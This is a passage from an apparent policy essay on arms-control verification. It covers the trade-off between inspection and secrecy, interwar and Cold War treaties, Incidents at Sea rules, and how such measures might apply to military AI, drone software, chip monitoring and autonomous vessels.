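The monitor must also not be tempted to exploit what it learns, which is the security requirement. Let W(m) be what the monitor would get from an attack or an arms race, a value that rises as it sees more. Let E be what the arming state would get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and T the total value of peace. The requirement is:

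W(m) + E ≤ T

If the two values add up to more than T, no division of T can satisfy both states. The security requirement therefore sets a maximum for m, and a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum m that deters cheating does not exceed it. If satellites and spies alone can reach that minimum, the states can make a deal without inspections.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, there would be no maximum, and some deal would always be possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat or how little the states trusted each other. On this view, the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors might see besides cheating. The appendix extends the game to two states that can both arm. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

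### An invented example

Suppose peace is worth 100 points to two states together. A deal would prevent an arms race that would destroy 10 of those points and leave each state with 45. A state loses 0.2 points each time it tries to cheat. If it secretly builds extra missile silos, it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each round, and would then get 75 points instead of 45. If it secretly loads forbidden targeting software onto its drones, success would bring only 67.5 points, but the chance of succeeding is 40 percent because software is quick to change.

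| | Missile silos | Drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | 0.1 × 30 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 0.4 × 22.5 − 0.2 = 8.8 |
| Expected loss from cheating | (0.1 + 0.9m) × 10 | (0.4 + 0.6m) × 10 |
| **Lowest m that deters cheating** | **0.2** | **0.8** |
| Value of expelling inspectors and arming | 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 45 − 0.2 = 47.8 | 0.4 × 67.5 + 0.6 × 45 − 0.2 = 53.8 |
| Most that inspections may add to a rival's 45 points in a fight | 100 − 47.8 − 45 = 7.2 | 100 − 53.8 − 45 = 1.2 |
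| What complete access would add | 1 | 4 |
| **Highest m that is safe** | **1** | **0.3** |

For the silos, monitoring at 0.2 deters cheating and gives the rival only 0.2 points, far below the 7.2 above which a deal would fail. Satellites might reach that level without inspectors. For the drones, monitoring at 0.8 would give the rival 3.2 points, but the deal would fail above 1.2. At the safe level of 0.3, a cheat expects to lose 5.8 points, too little to outweigh the temptation of 8.8. If both states are in this position, neither can accept the monitoring that the other needs.

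The speed of software hurts the deal by making both cheating and expelling the inspectors more tempting. (The example calculates the lowest m with each side's prospects in a fight held fixed. Openness would change those prospects and push the lowest m for drones even higher.) But if someone invented a way to check drone software that exposed only a quarter as much, the states could safely accept complete monitoring and a deal would be possible.

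### Warships and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after 1990, the Cold War, and the arms talks between the two world wars. The interwar case is the most useful for AI because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapons at once. In the Washington and London treaties, they agreed to limit large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long from some source.

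The same governments failed to limit aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could soon switch to bombers, and spies could not easily tell how much of a country's industry was ready to do so. Inspectors probably could have told. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know.

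This fits the theory well, though Britain wanted to hide its weakness partly from France, which was relying on a British guarantee against Germany. Britain therefore risked losing a partner's confidence, whereas the danger in the game is that the monitor uses what it learns to attack or out-arm the other side. Being able to check a limit also does not make it last. Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s after political changes at home.

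### Where AI falls

Aircraft were hard to limit because military and civilian planes had so much in common. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) divides this problem into two parts. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, based on its physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When the uses look alike, a limit needs more monitoring. The second is how widely armed forces and industry have built the technology into their operations. Inspectors of a widely used technology learn about many things besides the limited weapon, so each inspection is more dangerous for the inspected country. The paper rates 24 military technologies, some in more than one period.

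| | Few uses | Built into many forces and industries |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

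Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans had trouble explaining how they could prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about its space systems.

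Technologies can move between these categories. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities to launch space rockets and test missiles. By the early 1970s most missiles were in silos, which nobody used to launch satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this made the treaties of the 1970s easier to verify, whereas Coe and Vaynman credited better spy satellites. The two changes came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because better satellites will not help much if there is nothing to see, but states could choose to build military systems that look different from civilian ones.

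Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to be hard to check without exposing secrets, for two reasons. Any sign that a system is military may lie deep in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. AI is also becoming part of so many weapons and commercial products that even a limited look at one algorithm might reveal others. They conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

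That forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies don't include AI, because they left out anything that only improves other weapons. They also discuss AI as a whole, while a proposed limit might cover one narrow use. Military and civilian chemical technology were also hard to tell apart, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt with that by banning only the use of gas in war, which everyone could see.

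### Inspecting the software or the drone

A state that wanted to check a rival's drone software could ask to inspect it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. A device on the drone could report every change to the software, but an ordinary improvement just before a conflict might then look like cheating. The owner could also store the permitted program on a chip that nobody can rewrite, but an army might not want that, since it couldn't update the software to fix faults or respond to an enemy's new tactics.

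The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers some hope that negotiators can make inspections less revealing. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that future methods might similarly verify how a program behaves without disclosing its code.

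Even complete access might not reveal a violation. Experts on both sides could agree on what the missile sensor's neutron measurements meant, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers who study the inside of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector might therefore have a drone's entire program and still not know whether it would attack people. Coe and Vaynman's assumption that enough access always reveals a violation may hold for hidden missiles, but not yet for neural networks.

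States could also hand inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether a state has complied. In principle, that would remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust the body, and the United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself.

Another option is to limit something visible, such as a drone's size, weight or payload, rather than its software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, whether or not they choose their own targets. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A broad ban is easier to check, but armies would also have to give up remotely controlled drones, which the ban was not meant to address. Cheating would still be possible, since small civilian drones can look much like military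 ones. Limits on visible features seem more promising for large craft that have no civilian equivalent.

### Counting chips

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which inspectors can count, but counting them does not show what they are doing. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors who visited a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Proposals for verification therefore involve monitoring the chips while they run.

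The fullest survey of these methods is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six mostly independent ways of checking what a data centre does:

- security features inside the chips that record what they compute
- devices on the cables that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
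- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Like the sensor at the missile factory, these sensors measure something on the outside and could leave the model and its data private. But in 2025 much of this equipment did not exist, or nobody had seriously tried to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around the technical methods until research made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

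It is also unclear what the equipment should measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing used to train a model as a stand-in for danger, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a more direct rule. Inspectors could confirm that a state had stayed below a computing limit and still not know whether its models were safe.

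Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and asked where enforcement would break down first. They think states could control chips in monitored buildings, if necessary by cutting the power, and could keep track of new chips because only a few companies can make them. The weak point is finding chips that a state has already hidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes with fair confidence that large data centres can be found, and intelligence agencies probably know about them already. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller sites.

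Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A million would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could do better. But as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips, the sites that matter will get smaller and harder to find.

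Koopmanschap and Barten's findings are about technical feasibility and leave out legal objections and concerns about sovereignty. They expect monitored sites to be controllable because inspectors would start with continuous physical access, backed up by cameras and sensors. A company might accept such near-complete monitoring in a commercial data centre, but an army that trains models on secret intelligence would have much more to hide.

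Chip monitoring could support a cap on training the largest models, but it would not show whether a particular drone can choose its own targets. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check military limits, but only for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which are closer to what a small drone might carry.

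### What a rival can see for itself

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in this position try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. Rules about keeping a distance at sea suit this approach, because another navy can see whether a vessel obeys them. In the invented example, monitoring would be close to 1 and would expose almost nothing. A notice of a large exercise is also fairly easy to check, because satellites can see the troops and ships taking part.

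Under this approach, other states can respond to a violation only after it has happened. Lamberth and Scharre add that a software update can quickly change how a vessel behaves, so a hundred safe encounters do not guarantee that the next one will be safe. A government could keep to the rules for years and then break them in the crisis where it had the most to gain. The risk seems acceptable for everyday patrols, because one dangerous manoeuvre rarely gives a state a decisive advantage.

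Other promises are much harder to check. Suppose two states agree that a human will approve every strike. A state under attack cannot tell from a missile whether an officer or a program chose to fire it. To prove that an officer did, the attacker would have to reveal how orders pass through its command system, who can give them and how long they take. An enemy could use that information to disrupt the system in a war. The trade-off between verification and secrecy may therefore be as severe as it is for drone software, even though the promise does not limit any weapons.

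Claims about testing are hard to check for similar reasons. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that states can share test results without revealing how they built a model. A state that disclosed a fault in advance might also be more believable if it later blamed an accident on that fault. They cite, as a sign that sharing is acceptable, a 2023 event where AI companies let members of the public try to make their models misbehave. But an army risks more than the embarrassment a company may face when its chatbot fails. If it admits that its targeting system mistakes a certain pattern for a tank, it tells its enemies how to fool the system.

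A state that shares its test results can choose which ones to share. Shoker and colleagues suggest joint sessions in which both sides watch a model being tested. That would make it harder to invent results, but a state could still test one version and deploy another.

A false claim about testing usually matters less than a secret breach of a weapons limit, because a state that believes the claim still has all its own weapons. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, an agreement needs less monitoring when states are less tempted to cheat. False claims are more dangerous in a crisis, when a government that has told its rival about a fault could order an attack, blame the fault, and gain time while the rival decides whether to believe it.

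Records might help with both problems. Each time an officer approved a strike, the state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. After a disputed strike, it could disclose that one record, and its rival could confirm that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was published. The rival would still have to trust that the record was true when the officer made it.

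## Whether hotlines and rules of conduct have reduced dangerous incidents

Rivals have long exchanged warnings and complaints, so there is some history by which to judge these measures. The most useful cases are those in which neither side gave up weapons, because smaller arsenals cannot then explain a fall in danger. The United States and the Soviet Union made three such agreements, covering a hotline, incidents at sea and missile launches. India and China agreed on rules for soldiers who meet on their disputed border.

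### The hotline in two Middle Eastern wars

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggesting a way out took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports by commercial telegraph, and a bicycle messenger collected them. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Radio Moscow to save time. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which started working at the end of August.

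The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. Text travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. Writing is slower than talking, but a leader can show a written message to advisers before answering it. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so they would soon have noticed a failure.

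Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American aircraft carrier launched planes to help it. Egypt had just accused the United States of bombing it on Israel's behalf, so American planes heading towards the Egyptian coast could have looked like proof. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Cairo. Nobody can know how Moscow would have reacted without the message, but the hotline was built to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

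Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet in the Mediterranean closer to Syria, and a ceasefire took hold that day. A hotline can deliver a threat as quickly as a reassurance, but even a threat may be useful if one side would otherwise learn the other's intentions too late.

In the next Arab-Israeli war, Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon exchanged hotline messages on 23 October 1973 about ceasefire violations. Brezhnev sent the most alarming Soviet message a day later, in a letter delivered through his embassy rather than the hotline. He wrote that he might send troops to the region alone if the Americans would not join him, and the United States responded by putting its forces on alert worldwide. The hotline was working throughout, but it did not prevent the alert, because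 the Americans had understood the letter and wanted to deter Brezhnev from sending troops.

The hotline was never meant to make incidents less frequent, and neither war shows that it did. Events at sea in October 1973 are a better test of whether safety measures reduce incidents. The American and Soviet navies had agreed on rules in 1972, and during the 1973 war nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports that they had no serious incidents.

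### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

In the first years of the Cold War, the deadliest encounters were in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border, sometimes crossing it, and Soviet forces attacked them. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites an estimate that more than 200 American airmen were lost. These incidents became less severe in the 1960s, after the United States stopped flying over Soviet territory and satellites took over some of the intelligence gathering. This improvement happened without an agreement, so later improvements may also have had other causes.

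Meanwhile the Soviet navy was growing and sailing further from home. On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer kept trying to get close to an American aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan, which the destroyer USS Walker was protecting. An observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards in about two hours, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). The two destroyers then scraped along each other for about a minute. The next day a different Soviet destroyer turned across the Walker's path, and the collision left a hole in each ship above the waterline.

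Each government blamed the other. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested giving American captains guidance on protecting their ships, including by using their weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, called this irresponsible and asked readers of the newspaper *Izvestiya* to imagine warships shooting at each other whenever they collided.

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while flying close passes by an American carrier, killing its crew, but the Soviet Union still did not accept the offer. On 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier Ark Royal to disrupt its flying. The carrier hit the destroyer, knocking seven Soviet sailors into the water, and two of them died. The Soviet Union agreed to talks the next day.

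The deaths may have hastened a decision that the Soviets were already considering. Redden and Saunders quote a Soviet interpreter who said privately during the negotiations that his navy's leaders worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill to operate close to American ships far from home. If he was right, the Soviets wanted rules partly to control their own captains.

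### The rules of 1972

Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It applies to ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not hinder a formation, or a carrier launching or recovering aircraft. A ship may spy on another but must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it.

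The agreement also forbids behaviour that a captain could mistake for the start of an attack. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in a mock attack, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol prohibits mock attacks on civilian ships.

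The agreement does not say how far apart ships and aircraft must stay. The Soviets wanted fixed distances, but the Americans preferred general rules of good conduct. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, a deal was possible only because the Soviets gave way in return for a promise that the two sides could revisit the question. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) shows that the treaty referred the question to a committee. Russian politicians were still raising it in 2016.

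The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, which the United States insisted on leaving out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Submarines are protected mainly by staying hidden, and a captain can't follow a rule to keep clear of a vessel he can't detect. Surface ships were easier to regulate because they could see each other.

### Complaints between admirals

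When the US Navy believes that the Soviet (now Russian) navy has broken the rules, it informs the other side's naval attaché in Washington rather than going through the foreign ministries. The other navy likewise informs the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations from both navies also meet once a year to review what has happened. The Americans stamped the papers they prepared for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. In the agreement's first year, the navies also worked out signals that captains could use to tell each other what they intended to do.

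Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American side at the first review, in 1973. The naval historian David Winkler reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that Weinel told his staff to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. He wanted both sides to admit that their games of chicken were foolish. The officers only had to discuss encounters that both navies had witnessed, which avoided the conflict between openness and secrecy that defeats so many limits on weapons.

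In September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels that were trying to recover the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed channel, and the harassment stopped. Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next review. This episode is better evidence that the channel worked than a general decline in incidents would be, because the harassment stopped after a specific complaint, at a time when relations between the two governments were terrible.

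Each side changed some of its practices after the other complained. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters earlier in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual review "and those practices stopped." The Soviets had complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

Captain Edward Melanson, one of the American delegates, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it let them deal directly with the US Navy, and no other Soviet service had a similar arrangement. Pedrozo did not want China's navy to gain this kind of prestige, but it seems to have been one reason the Soviet navy kept the rules.

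In 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. The Americans had sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and they alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, followed by two more incidents that month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. Cifrino's reasons were that the Soviets could call it a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was where the Americans were supposed to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow in May but turned down the lavish social programme, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

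Five years later the United States did postpone the meeting, from May to November, after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. It had already suspended its other military contacts with the Soviet Union.

### From a hundred incidents a year to forty

Supporters usually cite a fall from about a hundred incidents a year to forty within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo, who opposed a similar agreement with China, repeats this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. He does not explain who counted the incidents or how serious an encounter had to be to be included.

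The count in Winkler's history of the subject is hard to reconcile with this one. It lists over 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies from 1972 to 2016, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, or about seven a year. At forty a year, the American and Soviet navies alone would have passed 300 before the end of 1980. Either incidents kept falling steeply after the first two years, or the two counts use different definitions. It is therefore more certain that incidents fell than by how much.

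Remarks by Lehman, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, suggest that incidents declined. In 1983 he said that this area of relations with the Soviets was "getting better rather than worse", and in 1985 he said that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He was expanding the fleet to compete with the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter Moscow. But he gave no numbers in these remarks, and he was praising an arrangement that his own navy ran.

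Incidents had also fallen before there was any agreement. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, partly because the United States had told the Soviets it was concerned. The number rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in an exercise called Okean. If the count of a hundred comes from a bad year like that one, some of the later fall might have happened without the agreement.

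Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, could also explain why the navies behaved better in 1972 and 1973, but it cannot explain why Lehman still saw improvement in 1983 and 1985, when détente was over.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that both navies had come to want restraint. By 1970 Soviet ships and aircraft were collecting intelligence off the American coasts, and American crews could harass them just as Soviet crews harassed Americans. Redden and Saunders think that this shared exposure to harassment, along with fear of escalation, helped bring about the agreement. The same motives could have produced restraint without one. However, pilots who want to show restraint still need to know which manoeuvres the other side finds threatening, and the exchanges about harassment and bomber escorts show that the navies learned this from each other.

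Changes in where the fleets sailed probably matter less. By 1980 the Soviets were keeping part of their navy closer to home to guard their missile submarines, which may have reduced encounters in distant waters. This shift came too late to explain a fall in incidents within two years, and it also brought American ships such as the Harlan County into the Barents Sea.

Almost all of this evidence is American. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, accepts that incidents became much rarer and less severe after 1972, but complains that the book uses virtually no Russian sources. A Soviet list of incidents might include American behaviour that the Americans considered normal. Even so, the agreement probably contributed somewhat to the initial fall in incidents, and more to keeping them less common when relations worsened.

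### Deliberate collisions

Rules meant to prevent accidents work less well when a government wants to create danger. In August 1979 Soviet warplanes made more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea, although the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement banned mock attacks. In 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of another American destroyer there.

The worst incident took place on 12 February 1988, when the American warships Yorktown and Caron sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's waters if they do nothing to threaten it. The Soviet Union did not accept that foreign warships had this right in the Black Sea. A Soviet frigate warned by radio that it had orders to strike the American ships. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) uses the ships' own messages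 to reconstruct what happened next. The frigate came within fifty feet of the Yorktown and turned into it, denting the hull and disabling two missiles. A smaller Soviet ship bumped the Caron and scraped its paint.

The Caron reported this as a violation of the 1972 agreement, but the agreement covers only the high seas, and both ships were less than eleven nautical miles from the coast. Each side knew what the other was doing and why, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. The CIA judged that the Soviet political leadership had almost certainly approved the collisions as a firm but measured response. Soviet officers said afterwards that nobody had thought of using weapons, and that the American crew had been smiling and taking pictures.

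The two governments ended these confrontations by settling the legal dispute behind them. In September 1989 they agreed that all warships have a right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. The United States then told Moscow that it had no reason to keep demonstrating this right in Soviet waters. Aceves credits the American voyages with forcing the Soviets to negotiate seriously. McKinney emphasises the navies' annual review in 1988, where a Soviet admiral called the voyages unnecessarily provocative. The American admiral Henry Mustin agreed, then recommended that the United States back off. Both accounts may be right, since the admirals helped to solve a problem that the voyages had created.

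A separate agreement of June 1989 extended the rules on dangerous behaviour beyond the navies. It covered harmful use of lasers, accidental entry into the other side's territory and interference with its command networks. The armed forces could designate "special caution areas" in which they had to stay in contact. The agreement explicitly did not affect rights of passage.

Russian pilots have since violated the spirit of the 1972 rules, and probably the rules themselves. In April 2016, two attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017, another passed within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. The navies still held their review that July and another in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). The agreement was still in force in late 2023, nearly two years into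 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its survival shows that both governments find it useful to keep, but does not show that they obey it.

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical of the whole agreement. He argues from American records of the negotiations that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its own strategy, and that the result "merely changed the form of confrontation" (the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*). That is probably true, but it is a weak objection to a conduct rule, which succeeds if fewer people die even though the two navies go on confronting each other.

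### Notice of missile launches

In May 1988, three months after the collisions off Crimea, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of long-range missile launches. A side planning to launch a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and expected impact area. The notices go through permanent centres the two governments had set up to reduce nuclear risks. The agreement does not require either side to cancel tests or limit their number.

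When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notices required by that treaty but said it would continue sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The notices take little effort, and both sides benefit when the other's radar crews know what they are looking at. It is impossible to tell whether the notices have prevented a false alarm, because nobody can know how the crews would have reacted to the same launches without notice.

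Failures of these measures are easier to identify than successes. On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. The 1988 agreement did not cover such a launch, but Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could have authorised a nuclear response. The alarm ended when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Advance notice helps only if the receiving government passes it on to its radar crews.

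### Clubs and stones on the Indian-Chinese border

India and China have never agreed on where their border runs. Their troops patrol up to a "line of actual control", which the two sides draw differently in several places, so patrols sometimes meet on ground that both consider their own. Under a 1996 agreement, neither side may open fire or set off explosions within two kilometres of the line, except for routine practice on firing ranges. Under a 2005 protocol, soldiers who come face to face should stop, return to their bases and report to their headquarters, without using or threatening force.

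The 1996 agreement is an imperfect test of communication and safety measures alone, because the two governments also promised to reduce troops and heavy weapons near the line. But they never agreed on the ceilings, and both have since sent more forces to the area.

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought for hours with stones, clubs and iron rods in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. Some of the dead had fallen into the freezing river. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said that the Indian soldiers were carrying firearms but followed a long-standing practice of not using them in face-offs, under agreements made in 1996 and 2005.

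Although the soldiers had broken the rule against force, they largely followed the one against shooting, which probably saved lives. It may also have kept the fight in one valley, since gunfire could have brought in artillery from both sides, as it did in 1967 at the Nathu La pass, where scores of soldiers died.

As with the fall in naval incidents before 1972, though, the restraint began before the agreement credited with it. Nobody had died from gunfire on the line since 1975, twenty-one years before the rule. A written rule may still have helped maintain that restraint, because officers could train their soldiers to follow it and the first shot would be a clear violation.

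Indian and Chinese troops' habit of not using firearms on their disputed border weakened after the Galwan clash. Newspapers in India reported that the country's army had given local commanders permission to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. On 7 September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots, the first known shots on the border in 45 years. Each side accused the other of firing, but no wider battle followed.

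### What the lasting measures have in common

These measures survived wars, invasions and changes of government, and each gave both sides something they wanted even when relations were bad, such as the safe return of American and Soviet reconnaissance crews. Operators tested the hotline every day, the navies met almost every year, and the nuclear risk centres handled notices in quiet times as well as tense ones. When a crisis came, the people responsible already knew the procedure and often each other. American channels with China have been less continuous because Beijing has repeatedly suspended them.

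Violations of most conduct rules are easy to see. A soldier at Galwan, for example, knew whether anyone had fired. When a violation was harder to prove, such as a pilot flying slightly too close, the navies could argue about it in private.

None of the measures settled the dispute that had brought the forces together. This made them easier to agree on, but it meant that incidents could still happen where the dispute continued. The collisions off Crimea and the deaths at Galwan both happened in places where two governments disagreed about whose rules applied. The Soviet and American navies stopped colliding off Crimea only after their governments had resolved that disagreement, while India and China have not resolved theirs.

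Studying only the agreements that lasted can mislead, because others may have had regular meetings and visible rules and still collapsed. In that case, these features are helpful but not enough.

### The officer on the spot

Some of the older measures depend more than others on a person at the scene, which matters for the proposal to adapt the 1972 rules to autonomous vessels.

| Measure | Who has to act | What changes if the forces are autonomous |
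|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders and their staff in the capitals | Leaders can still talk, but a promise to stop is worth little if they cannot reach the machines |
| Launch notification | Officials who plan the launch and those who receive the notice | Very little; the notice could also go directly into warning software |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Captains and pilots within sight of each other | Software has to interpret "well clear" and recognise a mock attack |
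| India-China ban on firing | Every soldier near the line | The rule is simple enough to program |
| India-China procedure for face-offs | Patrol leaders who stop and withdraw | Machines have to recognise a patrol and tell a standoff from an attack |

The naval rules rely most on human judgment. American captains must defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent as well as actual attack, and intent can be hard to read. The aircraft that passed the Porter at over 500 knots needed less than a second to cover the last 200 yards. If its pilot had meant to attack, it would have been fatal for the captain to wait until the aircraft was that close before responding. A captain can consider that Russian pilots have done this before and that no war is under way. An autonomous ship could have the same information, but its designers would have to decide in advance how much weight to give it.

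Autonomous vessels would also change how navies correct mistakes. A Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot, and other pilots would hear about it. If an autonomous vessel came too close, its navy would have to change the software, and one update could correct the whole fleet more reliably than any reprimand. But the other navy would not know until the next encounters whether the update had worked.

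The ban on shooting looks better suited to machines than the other rules, since a drone that knows where the line is can follow a rule not to fire within two kilometres of it. But India and China do not agree on where the line is. The soldiers at Galwan could also fight without firing, terrible as that fighting was, whereas an armed drone may only be able to fire or give way.

Autonomous vessels would also revive the argument about fixed distances. The Americans could leave "well clear" undefined in 1972 because experienced sailors had a rough idea of what it meant. Engineers testing whether a vessel obeys the rule need a number, or at least a formula that accounts for speed and weather, and the two navies' versions would have to be compatible.

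## Whether sharing safety knowledge makes both sides safer

Two navies whose autonomous vessels follow compatible rules will probably have to compare testing methods, and each may learn something that improves its own fleet. A drone that reliably recognises a fishing boat is less likely to sink one by mistake and start a crisis. It is also better at finding enemy warships, and admirals who trust it may deploy it sooner. A government considering whether to help a rival with safety therefore has to weigh the danger of the rival's accidents against the danger of making its weapons more effective. American officials have faced this choice over nuclear weapons several times since the early 1960s and have not always decided the same way.

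### Coded locks and the Soviet Union

Designers of nuclear weapons try to ensure that a weapon always works when the country's leaders order its use and never works otherwise, but these two goals conflict. A permissive action link helps with the second goal. It is a lock that keeps a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rebellious officer who seizes the warhead cannot set it off. The lock adds nothing to the weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power, and it may make the weapon slightly less dependable in a war because the codes have to arrive in time.

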